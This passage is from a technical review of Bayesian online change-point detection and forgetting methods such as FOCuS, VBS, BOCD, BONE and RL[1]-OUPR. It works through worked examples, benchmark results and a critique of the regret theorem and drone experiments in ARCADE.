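Checking every possible split would take longer as the stream grows. FOCuS discards only splits that can never again be the best one, so its pruning does not affect the result, unlike the pruning in BOCD or VBS. The number of splits that remain grows only with the logarithm of the stream's length.

In Romano and colleagues' first example, the mean moves from 0 to 1 after observation 100, and the statistic passes a threshold of 20 at observation 141. Noise slowed this detection, which would have taken 25 observations instead of 41 if the averages before and after the change had differed by exactly 1. The user sets the threshold by simulation. Romano and colleagues generated 500 unchanged streams of 100,000 observations each, recorded the highest value of the statistic in each, and took the 99th percentile. For a detector that looks only for increases, this gave a threshold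 of 31.2, which about 1% of unchanged streams would exceed. At that threshold, if the change came after 100 observations and the averages differed by exactly 1, detection would take 46 observations.

Moen, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) automate this calibration for many kinds of test in their software, *gridcp*. When no model of the unchanged data is available, it resamples blocks from a stretch of real data without changes. They point out that one fast implementation of BOCD requires the user to specify how often changes happen but has no way to calibrate its false alarms. The same is true of VBS. A hazard rate or a prior change probability is an assumption about how often changes happen, and it doesn't translate directly into a rate of false alarms.

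One could calibrate VBS in the same way, by running it on unchanged streams and lowering ξ₀ until false detections are rare enough. But with ξ₀ fixed, VBS becomes less sensitive as the posterior gains weight. With a prior of 0.3 and β = 0.25, a single observation must lie 4.3 from the estimate to count as a change when the posterior has the weight of 25 observations, and 7.8 when it has the weight of 100.

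A threshold calibrated on clean normal data doesn't protect against outliers such as faulty readings. A single observation of 10 adds 9.5 to the CUSUM statistic, nearly twice the threshold above.

A detected change can also be real but unimportant. Moen and colleagues used a detector calibrated to a false-alarm probability of 0.001 to monitor the sound level of a building's ventilation system. It detected every switch between on and off, but it also flagged smaller changes while the system was running, which the user would have to filter out by size. The detector restarts from scratch after each alarm, so it can miss a second change soon after the first.

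CUSUM in its simple form is designed to detect a change in the mean, whereas Jiang and Bodenham's detector is designed to detect any change in the distribution. It compares each observation with a weighted average of past ones in a space of 1,000 random features. When new observations stop resembling the average, the detector lowers its forgetting factor so that older observations count for less, and it raises the factor again once the stream has settled.

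They set four detectors to an average run length of about 500 observations between false alarms, then changed the distribution of 20-dimensional data after 100 observations. When every variance fell to 0.3, their method took 13 observations on average to detect the change, and the others took 25, 671 and 861. When every mean moved by 1, another detector was faster, taking 4 observations compared with 9 for their method, but it raised false alarms in 9% of runs compared with 5%. The 2021 study has no comparison of this kind.

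### Human labels as a benchmark

*An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (van den Burg and Williams, 2020) is the usual reference for real data. It compares 14 algorithms with the changes that five people marked in each of 37 time series. According to Wendelberger and colleagues, BOCD with tuned settings did best on the series with several variables. Li and colleagues did not use this collection, although it was published before their conference paper.

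One of its main scores is F₁, which combines *precision* P (the share of detections that match a mark) with *recall* R (the share of marks that the method detects, averaged over the annotators):

F₁ = 2PR/(P + R).

A detection counts as correct if it lies within five observations of a change that a person marked on a plot. An online detector's correct response six observations after the mark therefore counts as both a false detection and a missed change. The marks also depend on who made them, because people disagree about what they see in a plot.

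In 2026, Jiang and Bodenham tested four methods, including their own, on 28 series from the collection. Theirs scored best or tied for best on 17. On the drilling data, it scored 0.59, while the other three scored between 0.31 and 0.48. These scores overstate how well all four methods would do in practice, because each method used the settings that scored best on each series, and finding those settings requires labels.

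## How does it compare with other ways of forgetting?

VBS weakens its posterior by a fixed factor β only when it infers a change. Other Bayesian methods estimate from the data how much to forget, or forget what they learned about some parameters but not others. Duran-Martin and colleagues fit twenty published methods into one framework, BONE (generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments), which makes them easier to compare.

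### The choices behind each method

Every method in BONE starts from a model that predicts the target, such as a linear regression or a neural network. Four other choices determine how the method handles change: what it infers about change, which prior it uses for the new data, how it updates the parameters, and how it weights competing hypotheses. BONE allows any rule for the prior, including tempering.

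The first four rows below are methods from earlier sections. The last three are explained next.

| Method | What it infers about change | Prior for the new data | Parameter update | Hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCL | Nothing | Old posterior | Variational | One |
| Bayesian forgetting | Nothing | Old posterior, pulled towards the original prior at a fixed rate | Variational | One |
| BOCD | Run length | Posterior from the current run, or the original prior after a change | Exact | All run lengths |
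| VBS | Change history | Old posterior, tempered after a change | Variational, or exact for regression | The K histories it keeps |
| Learned rate | One retention rate | Old posterior, pulled towards the original prior at that rate | Linear approximation | One |
| Separate rates | A retention rate for each parameter | The same, parameter by parameter | Variational | One |
| RL[1]-OUPR | A single run length | Old posterior, pulled towards the original prior, or a full reset | Any | One |

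BONE classifies some of these methods differently. It puts VCL among methods that select a subset of past data, which describes VCL with a coreset better than plain VCL. It also classifies the work of Kurle and colleagues in two ways, and lists VBS as if it kept every history.

The framework includes one kind of forgetting that VBS can't reproduce. *BAM: Bayes with Adaptive Memory* (Nassar, Brennan and colleagues, 2022) also uses a sequence of 0s and 1s, but its 1s mark the past observations that belong to the current regime. The model can therefore drop January's data in February and use them again in March. VBS can restore data it has tempered only by switching to a history in its beam that never tempered them.

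### A forgetting rate learned from each observation

Titsias, Galashov and colleagues (2024), in *Kalman Filter for Online Classification of Non-Stationary Data*, replace the yes-or-no change variable with a number v between 0 and 1. In BONE's notation, the prior for the next observation has

mean vμ + (1 − v)μ₀ and variance v²Σ + (1 − v²)Σ₀,

where μ and Σ describe the old posterior, and μ₀ and Σ₀ the original prior. This is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck form of forgetting, with a rate that can change at every step. Duran-Martin and colleagues call v the probability of a change, but the formula treats it as the share of the old estimate to keep. With v = 1 the model forgets nothing, and with v = 0 it restarts.

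The method picks v after seeing the target, as the value that would have made that target most probable:

v* = argmax p(yₜ | xₜ, v, past data).

In the running example, 25 observations average 0, the noise variance is 1, and the original prior has mean 0 and variance 9. The predictive mean is 0 for every v, and the predictive variance ranges from 1.04 (v = 1) to 10 (v = 0). A normal density with mean 0 is highest at y when its variance equals y², so the best v makes the predictive variance as close to y² as possible.

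If the next observation is within 1.02 of the estimate, v stays at 1. If it is 2 away, v drops to 0.82, which gives a prior variance of 3 and a predictive variance of 4. The old data then have the weight of a third of one observation. If it is more than 3.16 away, v drops to 0.

Solving for v exactly would make the model discard old data far too often, because nearly a third of the observations in a stable stream lie more than 1.02 from the estimate. In practice, the method moves v by small gradient steps. If it starts from v = 1 and takes one step on v itself with a learning rate of 0.0001, an observation of 2 lowers v to 0.9975, and the old data keep the weight of about 12 observations. The learning rate therefore has much the same role as the prior change probability in VBS, and the user still has to choose it.

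VBS compares only two degrees of forgetting, and its prior can favor the weaker one, whereas the learned rate can take any value in the range. BONE's general formula allows a prior on v, but the estimate above omits it, so only the small steps prevent overreaction.

This approach suits gradual drift whose speed varies. A sudden change may take several steps to register. The output is a rate, so a user who wants a list of change points has to decide which rates count as changes. In *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection*, Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026) train a second network to monitor a neural version of the Kalman filter. This network's score is a similar continuous signal, but it determines when the filter learns and how strongly.

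### Separate rates for separate parameters

A single rate has the same drawback as tempering, because every parameter forgets when only a few have changed. In *Non-stationary Learning of Neural Networks with Automatic Soft Parameter Reset*, Galashov, Titsias and colleagues (2024) give each parameter i its own rate. The prior for that parameter has

mean vᵢμᵢ + (1 − vᵢ)μ₀ᵢ and variance vᵢ²σᵢ² + (1 − vᵢ²)σ₀ᵢ².

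The reset is "soft" because a parameter can go any part of the way back to its original prior.

A linear model shows how the data could tell the parameters apart. Parameter i contributes

xᵢ² × (vᵢ²σᵢ² + (1 − vᵢ²)σ₀ᵢ²)

to the predictive variance, where xᵢ is its input. If the input is 0, changing vᵢ has no effect on the prediction, so a surprising target gives no reason to reset that parameter. If the input is large, a lower vᵢ makes the surprise much more probable. The gradient therefore assigns most of the forgetting to parameters with large inputs and narrow posteriors.

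One observation is often not enough to tell which parameter moved. Suppose two parameters each have an estimate of 0, a variance of 0.04 and an input of 1, and the target is 3. The evidence is highest when their prior variances add up to 8, and any split of that total between them gives the same evidence. The rates can diverge only over many observations with different inputs.

This method suits partial drift, such as a fault in one gas sensor out of many, provided the inputs vary enough to identify the faulty sensor. Like methods that forget only where new data arrive, it misses changes in a parameter while that parameter's input is 0.

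### Discounting gradually, resetting when necessary

Duran-Martin and colleagues use their framework to build a new method, RL[1]-OUPR, for streams with both slow drift and sudden jumps. It combines one run length (RL[1]), an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck discount (OU) and a prior reset (PR).

For each observation, the method compares two explanations. Either the current segment continues, or a new one has begun and the original prior applies. If κ is the prior probability of a change, the probability that the segment continues is

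ν = (1 − κ) p(yₜ | old posterior) / [(1 − κ) p(yₜ | old posterior) + κ p(yₜ | original prior)].

The next step depends on a threshold ε.

- If ν > ε, the prior has mean νμ + (1 − ν)μ₀ and variance ν²Σ + (1 − ν²)Σ₀.
- If ν ≤ ε, the model returns to μ₀ and Σ₀.

It then updates on the same observation. (The paper's sentence introducing the rule reverses the two conditions, but the formula and pseudocode agree with the version here.) With ε = 0.5, the model resets when a new segment is at least as probable as the old one. With ε = 0 it only discounts, and with ε = 1 it resets every time and never learns.

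The next table compares the prior's weight, measured in observations, under the two new rules and greedy VBS when the new observation arrives in the running example. RL[1]-OUPR uses κ = 0.01 and ε = 0.5, the learned rate is set to its exact optimum instead of being updated by gradient steps, and VBS uses β = 0.25 and a prior change probability of 0.1.

| New observation | Learned rate | RL[1]-OUPR | Greedy VBS |
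|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 10.2 | 25 |
| 1 | 25 | 7.7 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2.8 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.11 (full reset) | 0.11 (full reset) | 25 |
| 7 | 0.11 (full reset) | 0.11 (full reset) | 6.25 |

In the first row, surprisingly, RL[1]-OUPR loses more than half of its accumulated weight even though the observation is exactly where the model expected it. Its ν is 0.997, but the remaining 0.3% lets in some of the original prior, whose variance is 225 times that of the posterior.

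This discount applies at every step. Even if every observation equalled the estimate, the weight would settle at about 4.5 observations with κ = 0.01, and at about 14 with κ = 0.001. A narrower original prior would make the discount milder. The method therefore never stops forgetting, which helps when the parameters drift constantly but wastes data when they don't. VBS has the opposite bias in this example. It keeps everything until the evidence of a change is strong, and then discards only three quarters.

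### How the methods did under four kinds of drift

In their main experiments, Duran-Martin and colleagues compare four rules on the same prediction model: RL[1]-OUPR, the single learned rate, fixed noise added at every step, and BOCD. They usually let BOCD keep only one run length, which seriously handicaps it. They plot the errors and draw their conclusions mostly from the rankings.

In the first experiment, a small neural network with two hidden layers of four units predicts electricity load an hour ahead from weather data. The dataset has 31,912 hourly observations from March 2017 to November 2020. Duran-Martin and colleagues tuned each method on the first 300 observations, about 13 days, and ran it on the rest.

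Around 7 March 2020, at the start of the Covid restrictions, the daily cycle in the load largely disappeared. RL[1]-OUPR and fixed noise adapted fastest. Before the change, one-run BOCD restarted about twice a day, presumably because it treated the ordinary rise and fall of demand as new segments. Afterwards it stopped restarting and adapted more slowly. Over the whole period, RL[1]-OUPR had the lowest average error.

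Duran-Martin and colleagues rescaled the load by its recent average and spread, with a half-life of 20 hours, before passing it to any of these methods. This rescaling did part of the adapting, because it would mostly remove a lasting change in the level of demand within a few days. The experiment therefore tests adaptation to the shape of the daily cycle more than to the level of demand.

In the second experiment, a classifier has to follow a rotating boundary without knowing when or how it moves. The two true coefficients are 10 sin(5°t) and 10 cos(5°t), so the boundary makes ten full turns over 720 steps. Data from 36 steps ago come from a boundary with its two sides swapped, and data older than about 18 steps hurt more than they help. RL[1]-OUPR made the fewest errors. BOCD improved with more run lengths and a better κ but still made more errors than RL[1]-OUPR. This makes sense because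 a model of stable segments doesn't fit a boundary that turns at every step.

In a variant of this task, the two coefficients jump to random values between −2 and 2 with probability 0.01 at each step, and otherwise drift by a random amount with standard deviation 0.01. RL[1]-OUPR, the learned rate and fixed noise did about equally well, and one-run BOCD did worst. But with more than three run lengths, BOCD at its best κ beat RL[1]-OUPR. The drift between two jumps adds up to only about 0.1, so the stream is close to the series of stable, unrelated segments that BOCD assumes.

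This result is the most relevant to VBS. Keeping several hypotheses was worthwhile when changes were abrupt, even with the crudest form of forgetting, but it did not make up for the wrong kind of forgetting when the drift was smooth.

The third task is a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses one of ten options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. Each option's chance of paying out drifts at every step by a random amount with standard deviation 0.03. Duran-Martin and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 10,000 steps and measured regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best option. The methods ranked much as they did on the rotating boundary, which the researchers attribute to the similar drift. When an option goes untried for 100 steps, its chance of paying out typically moves by about 0.3, so the old estimate is of little use and returning to the original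 prior is a sensible default.

The last comparison tests segmentation as well as prediction. The data follow a series of curves, each starting where the previous one ends, so the old segment is informative about the new one. RL[1]-OUPR again predicted best over 100 trials, but it detected far fewer changes than there were. A run-length method that keeps part of the old knowledge predicted less well but found about the right number of changes. After a change, this method's prior is a single normal distribution with the mean and variance of the mixture of old posteriors. BOCD raised many false alarms, and each one made its predictions worse for a while. As on the 2021 benchmark, good predictions did not imply accurate change points.

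Duran-Martin and colleagues derive the formulas for VBS but do not include it in their experiments, so BONE provides no direct evidence of how well it performs. Duran-Martin's (2025) thesis, *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning*, which incorporates the paper, also leaves VBS out of the comparison. The experiments do support two ideas behind VBS, keeping part of the old posterior and keeping several hypotheses. But none of the tested methods keeps part of the old posterior by tempering it, so we still don't know whether tempering works better than a pull towards the original prior.

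### Forgetting only the block that changed

In a regression, the coefficients describe how the target depends on the inputs, and the noise variance describes how much of the target's variation the inputs leave unexplained. Either can change without the other. The regression form of VBS takes the noise variance as known, so it can detect a change in the coefficients when the data have only become noisier. In the running example with a batch of 25, quadrupling the noise variance raises the average log evidence ratio from −0.16 to 0.29, which favours tempering the coefficient estimate even though it is still correct.

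Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Online Change-Point Detection in Linear Regression with Autoregressive Errors*, give the coefficients and the variance separate change variables. Their method allows for errors that are correlated over time, and it learns that correlation continuously without resetting it. Each retained hypothesis has four extensions instead of two: keep both blocks, discount the coefficients, discount the variance, or discount both. The method then prunes the list to a fixed number of hypotheses, 10 in the simulations.

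If the coefficients have mean μ and precision matrix A, discounting them gives

new precision = A₀ + ηA and new mean = (A₀ + ηA)⁻¹(A₀μ₀ + ηAμ),

where μ₀ and A₀ describe a very weak baseline prior. This is tempering with a safety net, because the precision can never fall below A₀. The variance has an inverse-gamma distribution, a standard choice for positive quantities, with parameters a and d and mean d/(a − 2). Discounting it gives

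new a = 2 + η(a − 2) and new d = ηd.

The factor η cancels in the mean, so the estimate does not change and only the confidence drops. For example, η = 0.001 changes a from 1,002 to 3 and d from 1,000 to 1, but the mean remains 1.

Jeong and colleagues use that η in their simulations. It reduces the weight of 5,000 observations to 5, a far larger cut than any β makes in the main VBS experiments, so their reset is closer to a restart than to mild tempering. Their rule for weighting hypotheses includes the evidence for each new batch, a factor that the published VBS rule omits.

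They tested the method on sixteen simulated scenarios with 30 coefficients, 25,000 or 50,000 observations, and four or ten changes, which alternated between the coefficients and the variance. They repeated each scenario 200 times, for a total of 22,400 changes. To find out whether separate resets matter, they also ran a restricted version that had to discount both blocks or neither. Both versions had a prior probability of 0.99 for no reset.

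| Result | Separate resets | Joint resets only |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient changes detected | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Variance changes detected | 98.1% | 17.5% |
| Error in the variance, first batch after a variance change | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| Error in the variance, fourth batch after a variance change | 0.07 | 0.52 |

The joint version missed most of the variance changes because, by then, discounting the coefficients lowered the log evidence more than recognising the change raised it. In a rough calculation that ignores the correlated errors, after 5,000 observations, discounting a coefficient that hasn't moved lowers the log evidence from a batch of 250 by about 1.5 on average, so discounting all 30 lowers it by about 44. Recognising that the noise variance has doubled raises it by about 40, which is overwhelming evidence of a change by itself but not enough to offset that loss.

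VBS pays the same kind of penalty in a large network, where it tempers every weight.

A second experiment made both blocks change at once, which favours the joint version. All versions detected all 1,000 changes when any type of alarm counted. But the separate version identified only 84.3% of them as changes in both blocks, and it was slower to recover. In the first batch after a change, its nominal 95% region for the coefficients contained the true values 71% of the time, compared with 94% for the joint version. This was partly because of the prior, whose independent reset probabilities of 0.005 each give a double reset a probability of only 0.000025. Dividing the same total probability equally among the three kinds of reset raised correct identification to 95.6%.

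This comparison is the clearest support for selective forgetting in the recent work, because the two versions differ only in which resets they allow. It supports selection only between blocks that the user defines in advance. In each coefficient change, the method discounted all 30 coefficients, although only 15 moved. The simulated changes also fell only between batches, as in the 2021 image experiments.

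Jeong and colleagues also applied the method to Bitcoin price volatility, using 191,183 half-hour intervals from 2015 to 2025. In May 2021 the reset probability was close to 1 for the coefficients and about 0.0001 for the variance. In September 2024 it was 0.998 for the coefficients and 0.877 for the variance. Nobody knows the true change points, so these results only illustrate that the coefficient and variance blocks can behave differently on real data.

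One paper cites VBS as closely related work but leaves it out of its comparison because VBS can't identify whether the coefficients or the variance changed. The paper compares its own method with FOCuS and an older regression monitor. Its method detected changes more consistently than either, though FOCuS ran faster.

### Tempering with an anchor

A deployed network usually starts from a long training run, and what it learned there may be more useful than anything in the recent stream. Xu, Mateos Buckstein and Lu (2026), in *Online Bayesian Node Classification on Inductive Graphs under Distribution Shift*, temper the posterior at every batch but tie it to the trained solution. They classify the nodes of a growing graph, such as new papers in a citation network. A frozen graph neural network turns each node into a list of features. Only the last layer, which turns features into class probabilities,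 is Bayesian and continues to learn.

Call the tempering power λ and the strength of the anchor α. For each weight w, with trained mean m* and trained variance σ*², the update is

new posterior ∝ likelihood × (old posterior)^λ × exp(−α(w − m*)²/(2σ*²)).

The last factor penalises distance from the trained value, more heavily for weights that training determined precisely. The softmax likelihood has no exact update, so Xu and colleagues approximate the posterior with a normal distribution and move its mean by one damped step per batch.

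If α = 1 − λ, the last two factors amount to Bayesian forgetting with the trained posterior in place of the original prior. The trained posterior is a better choice because a network pulled back to its original prior would lose its training.

The anchor also prevents windup, in which a weight's precision declines towards 0 because new data carry no information about that weight. With the anchor, an undamped update brings the precision of such a weight to α/(1 − λ) times its trained value. This ratio is exactly 1 when λ = 0.995 (a memory of 200 batches) and α = 0.005.

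An anchor prevents the estimate from fully adapting to a lasting shift. Suppose a weight has a trained precision of 1,000, each batch adds a precision of 20, and α is 0.005. At every batch, the anchor pulls toward the trained value with a strength of 5, while the data pull toward the new value with a strength of 20. The estimate therefore never gets more than four-fifths of the way to the new value, however long the new conditions last. An anchor suits drift that stays near the training conditions or returns to them, but it is the wrong choice for a permanent shift.

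Xu and colleagues tested their method on five graph datasets, and it had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on all five. Its accuracy was up to 17 percentage points higher than the strongest competing method's on Cora, a citation network, and up to 14 points higher on a larger citation network.

These gains are weak evidence for selective forgetting. Several of the competing methods, such as averaging an ensemble of networks, carry no posterior from batch to batch. On Cora, training used 135 labelled nodes and another 2,573 arrived in the stream, so a method that keeps learning can use up to 19 times as many labels from the stream as from training. Much of the advantage could come from this continued learning rather than from selective forgetting. Setting λ = 1 and α = 0 turns the rule into ordinary Bayesian updating of the same last layer, so a comparison with that setting isolates the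 effect of forgetting. The method is also selective in a different sense from VBS, because it controls which weights may move and how far, but forgets at the same rate whether or not anything has changed.

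## What guarantees does it have, and what does deployment require?

Like the graph classifier of Xu and colleagues, *ARCADE* updates only the last layer of a neural network after training. It applies the main parts of VBS to robots: a binary change variable, tempering and a beam of change histories. It also has theorems and has been tested in real flights, so it is the best case for judging how such a method might perform in deployment.

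### A frozen encoder and a small Bayesian layer

The robot starts from a simple physical model, which predicts its next state from its current state and control input. The learned part corrects that prediction:

next state = physical prediction + θz + noise.

The *encoder*, a neural network, turns the state and the control input into a vector z of ℓ features, and the matrix θ turns those features into a correction. For the drone in the experiments, the state has 13 numbers and z has 8, so θ has only 104 coefficients. The encoder is trained beforehand and then frozen, and only θ is updated in flight. Because these updates use the exact formulas of Bayesian linear regression, the change test needs no lower bounds.

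The features have to vary in every direction, or the data won't determine all the coefficients. In a small test on a simulated cartpole (a cart balancing a pole), an ordinary encoder with two features placed nearly all inputs along one line. The training method in *ARCADE* adds a penalty that spreads them out, which also reduces the risk of windup.

Freezing the encoder limits what the robot can learn. If no combination of the eight features can describe the effect of a new condition, no value of θ will be right, however much data the robot collects. The researchers say that fixed features may become less suitable over a long deployment and suggest updating the encoder slowly.

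### How uncertainty reaches the controller

Many times a second, the controller plans the next second of flight by weighing deviations from the intended path against control effort. A matrix Q sets the penalty for deviations. *ARCADE* multiplies it by

1 + α₁ ln(1 + α₂σ²),

where σ² combines the uncertainty of the encoder, the uncertainty of θ within each history, and the disagreement between histories. On the drone, α₁ is 10 and α₂ is 1,000. A variance of 0.001 therefore makes the penalty about 8 times as large, and a variance of 0.01 makes it 25 times as large.

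The stated aim of this adjustment is to keep the robot away from states where its model is unreliable. But the penalty on control effort stays the same, so the robot also corrects deviations more forcefully when its model is more uncertain. The experiments don't test the method without the adjustment, so its contribution is unknown.

### Consistency and bounded variance

The first theorem in *ARCADE* assumes a stream that never changes. If the true correction is linear in the features and the data keep adding information in every direction, the estimate converges to the true θ and its variance shrinks to zero. The proof uses the ordinary Bayesian update throughout, so it applies to a learner that never infers a change and doesn't cover the effect of false detections.

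The second theorem is the limit on predictive variance mentioned earlier. Within a stable segment, the variance falls at least as fast as 1/t after t steps, which is the usual rate for regression. For the first step after a change, the proof assumes that tempering never makes the posterior wider than the prior from offline training. This assumption can fail immediately. In the cartpole experiment, the prior variance is 0.1 and tempering keeps 81% of the precision, so a change inferred at the first step raises the variance to 0.123. The remedy mentioned in the proof is to add the offline prior's precision back at each change, but the published algorithm doesn't do this.

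### The regret bound

The third theorem concerns *regret*, a learner's total loss minus that of a comparator chosen in hindsight. Here the loss is squared prediction error, and the comparator is the best sequence of θ values that changes at most κ times. Over T steps, *ARCADE* states that the regret is of order

log T + κℓ log T.

This would be a strong result. Each change would cost an amount that grows only with the logarithm of time, although the learner knows neither when the changes happen nor what θ becomes. (Even without a change, learning ℓ coefficients costs about ℓ log T, so the second term should have κ + 1 in place of κ.)

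The proof splits the regret into two parts. The first is the loss from averaging over the beam instead of following the history with the correct change times. The second is the loss from estimating θ within each segment, which remains even with the correct history.

For the second part, the proof treats every segment as a fresh learning problem, which contributes a term of ℓ log T. But the correct history tempers the old posterior once and keeps a fixed fraction γ of its weight instead of starting afresh. In *ARCADE*, γ = β², or 0.81 on the cartpole and 0.994 on the drone.

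In the running example, N observations average 0, the mean moves to 1, and N more observations follow. The table gives the expected squared error in estimating the new mean, summed over the N predictions after the shift, assuming the tempering happens exactly at the shift.

| N | No tempering | Keep 99.4% | Keep 81% | Restart from the original prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 | 51 | 46 | 6 |
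| 1,000 | 501 | 500 | 449 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 5,001 | 4,986 | 4,476 | 10 |

The total grows logarithmically only with a restart. With tempering, it is close to γN/(1 + γ), which is proportional to N for any fixed γ, so the proof doesn't establish the stated bound for a fixed β.

Tempering many times in a row would help, though reducing 1,000 observations to the weight of one takes about 33 temperings at γ = 0.81. The number needed grows only with log N, so some logarithmic bound may be provable for a method that keeps every history. That proof would need a different comparison history, because the one in the existing proof tempers only at the true changes.

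### What a pruned beam can lose

The first part of the proof has a gap too. It uses the standard result that averaging over K forecasters gives a loss at most about log K higher than following the best of them. This result requires the same K forecasters throughout, but the beam replaces some of its histories at every step, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the correct one is kept.

A history that tempers once at the shift may have to stay among the 5 to 15 retained histories for a long time before it becomes more probable than the history with no change. With 1,000 old observations, γ = 0.81 and the prior change probability of 0.05 from *ARCADE*, this takes 194 observations of exactly 1, even under the full Bayesian weights.

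The log K result also requires a loss that is *exp-concave*, meaning that e^(−α × loss) is a concave function of the prediction for some α > 0. Squared error has this property only if predictions and targets stay within a fixed range. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) makes the same point about quadratic loss on an unbounded space. A robot's states may well be bounded in practice, but the theorem would need to include that as an assumption.

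The fixed prior change probability, π, has a cost that the bound leaves out. Under the prior, the log probability of a history with κ changes is

κ ln π + (T − κ) ln(1 − π).

The log-likelihood of a full Bayesian average can fall below that of a given history of changes by at most the negative log of that history's prior probability. For 10 changes in 10,000 steps, this limit is 542 if the prior probability of a change at each step, π, is 0.05, and 79 if π is 0.001. At a fixed π, the limit grows in proportion to the number of steps, T. To get a logarithmic bound, the user has to set π near the true frequency of changes, κ/T, where κ is the number of changes.

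### Tracking the best expert

The theory of changing comparators is much older than VBS. In *Tracking the Best Expert*, Herbster and Warmuth (1998) studied a learner that combines the predictions of n fixed forecasters, or experts, when the best expert changes k times. The learner's extra loss over T trials is of order k log n + k log(T/k). After every update, their Fixed Share algorithm takes a fixed share of each expert's weight and redistributes it among all the experts. This share is the counterpart of π. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) uses Fixed Share with the true switching frequency as its benchmark for other methods.

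A regression has infinitely many possible values of θ instead of n experts. *Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments* (Hazan and Seshadhri, 2009) addresses this case. It begins with an example almost identical to the one in the table above, where the target is 1 for the first half of the stream and −1 for the second. A learner that predicts the average so far loses an amount proportional to T after the switch.

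The Follow-the-Leading-History algorithm starts a fresh copy of a base learner at every step. Each copy trains only on later data, and the algorithm averages the copies' predictions, giving more weight to copies that have predicted well. It removes copies on a fixed schedule, regardless of their performance. A copy that starts at step r × 2ᵏ, where r is odd, is kept for 2ᵏ⁺² + 1 steps. For example, a copy from step 96 (3 × 2⁵) is kept for 129 steps, while one from step 97 is kept for 5.

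This keeps the number of copies to the order of log T and guarantees that, for any past step s, one of the live copies started in the first half of the time since s. If the stream changes at step 1,000, then at step 1,200 one copy has trained on at least 100 steps of new data and nothing older. Pruning a beam by weight does not guarantee this.

For exp-concave losses, Hazan and Seshadhri prove that the regret on every interval is at most of order log² T. This also gives a bound for k changes. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) notes that the total regret over the intervals between changes is at most k + 1 times the worst regret on any interval. In *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*, Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026) give the bound for d parameters as dk log² T, and cite work from 2026 that reduces the dependence on time to a single logarithm.

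So methods that restart can attain regret close to what *ARCADE* states. One way to repair its proof would be to add a restart from the offline prior as a third extension of every history, and to prune histories on a schedule. This would take more computation and protect only against the worst case, since a restart discards knowledge that is still useful after a small shift.

A drone that repeatedly picks up and releases the same load alternates between two values of θ. Ideally, it would learn each value once, for a regret of about d + k. Assos and colleagues show that no fast algorithm can guarantee this in general, assuming a standard conjecture about the difficulty of finding hidden patterns in random networks. The theorem in *ARCADE* doesn't cover parameters that drift instead of jumping. *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (2026) gives a general way to turn a guarantee for jumps into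 one for drift, by running the same algorithm on a modified loss.

These bounds limit the total prediction error, but they don't guarantee safety, because a few bad predictions in a row can cause a crash.

### Cartpole and recorded flights

The cartpole simulation tests the detection of changes that occur at known times. Each of ten runs lasts 120 steps, with disturbances at steps 0, 40 and 80. The disturbances are a sideways push on the cart and a 10% cut in the masses of the cart and pole. The score is the total error over all steps.

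| Method | Total prediction error |
|---|---|
| Full method | 5.83 ± 1.18 |
| Without change detection | 10.28 ± 2.07 |
| Gaussian process | 12.53 ± 3.01 |
| Last layer updated by gradient descent | 17.76 ± 1.99 |
| No online learning | 24.03 ± 2.34 |

Change detection lowers the error by 43%, a large drop compared with the spread between runs. Tempering once per disturbance doesn't seem enough to explain this, since keeping 81% of the past in the running example lowers the total squared error by only about a tenth. The model probably tempered several times around each disturbance. *ARCADE* shows the detected changes for one run, where they are close to the true times, but reports no false-alarm rate or average delay.

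The version without change detection never forgets, so the comparison shows that forgetting helps but not that the model has to detect changes to forget. A version that tempers at every step would separate the effect of detection from that of forgetting, but it is missing here, as it was from the 2021 benchmark.

In the next test, which uses recorded flights, the researchers trained on flights with fixed loads of 10, 100 and 200 grams and tested on one-minute flights with 75, 125 and 175 grams. The full method's error was 5,103, against 5,152 for the closest competing method, Proto-MPC, which blends models trained for different loads. The difference is about 1%, reported without a measure of spread. The load stayed the same throughout each test flight, so the test measures adaptation to an unfamiliar load, not detection of a change.

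These flights do support one assumption of the theorems. On a flight with 125 grams, the information from the features grew steadily in every direction, and the direction with the most information had only 12 to 13 times as much as the direction with the least.

### Dropping a load in flight

In the most realistic test, the drone flies a figure of eight with a load swinging from a cable, and an electromagnet releases the load just before the second lap. The drone weighs about 550 grams, and the heaviest load weighs 175 grams, nearly a third as much. Each setting had ten trials. The table gives the tracking error in metres for three of the nine settings.

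| Controller | 75 g at 0.5 m/s | 125 g at 1.5 m/s | 175 g at 2.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical model only | 0.086 | 0.102 | 0.269 |
| Last layer updated by gradient descent | 0.077 | 0.082 | 0.178 |
| Bayesian layer, no change detection | 0.065 | 0.070 | 0.135 |
| Full method | 0.054 | 0.058 | 0.120 |

The full method had the lowest error in all nine settings and settled fastest after the drop, but most of the improvement comes from parts of the system other than change detection. With the heaviest load at the highest speed, the Bayesian layer without change detection lowers the error by 0.134 metres compared with the physical model. Adding change detection lowers it by another 0.015 metres.

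The benefit of change detection also hardly depends on the size of the change. It is between 0.009 and 0.015 metres in all nine settings, although the heaviest load is more than twice as heavy as the lightest. If the benefit came mainly from recovering after the drop, it would probably grow with the load. Some of it may come from adapting to the swinging before the release.

The listed settings make the benefit harder to explain. On the drone, γ is 0.994, so one tempering removes only 0.6% of the past information, and the predictions with and without a change are almost the same. The scoring rule in *ARCADE* would prefer a change at any single step only if the squared errors in the 13 state variables, each divided by its predicted variance, added up to about 490, compared with a normal total of 13. It is hard to see how a falling load could produce such errors in one step, or how such mild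 tempering could bring the quick recovery. The paper calls the update a reset of the posterior's uncertainty, which doesn't fit these numbers. The paper also doesn't report how often the model tempered in flight.

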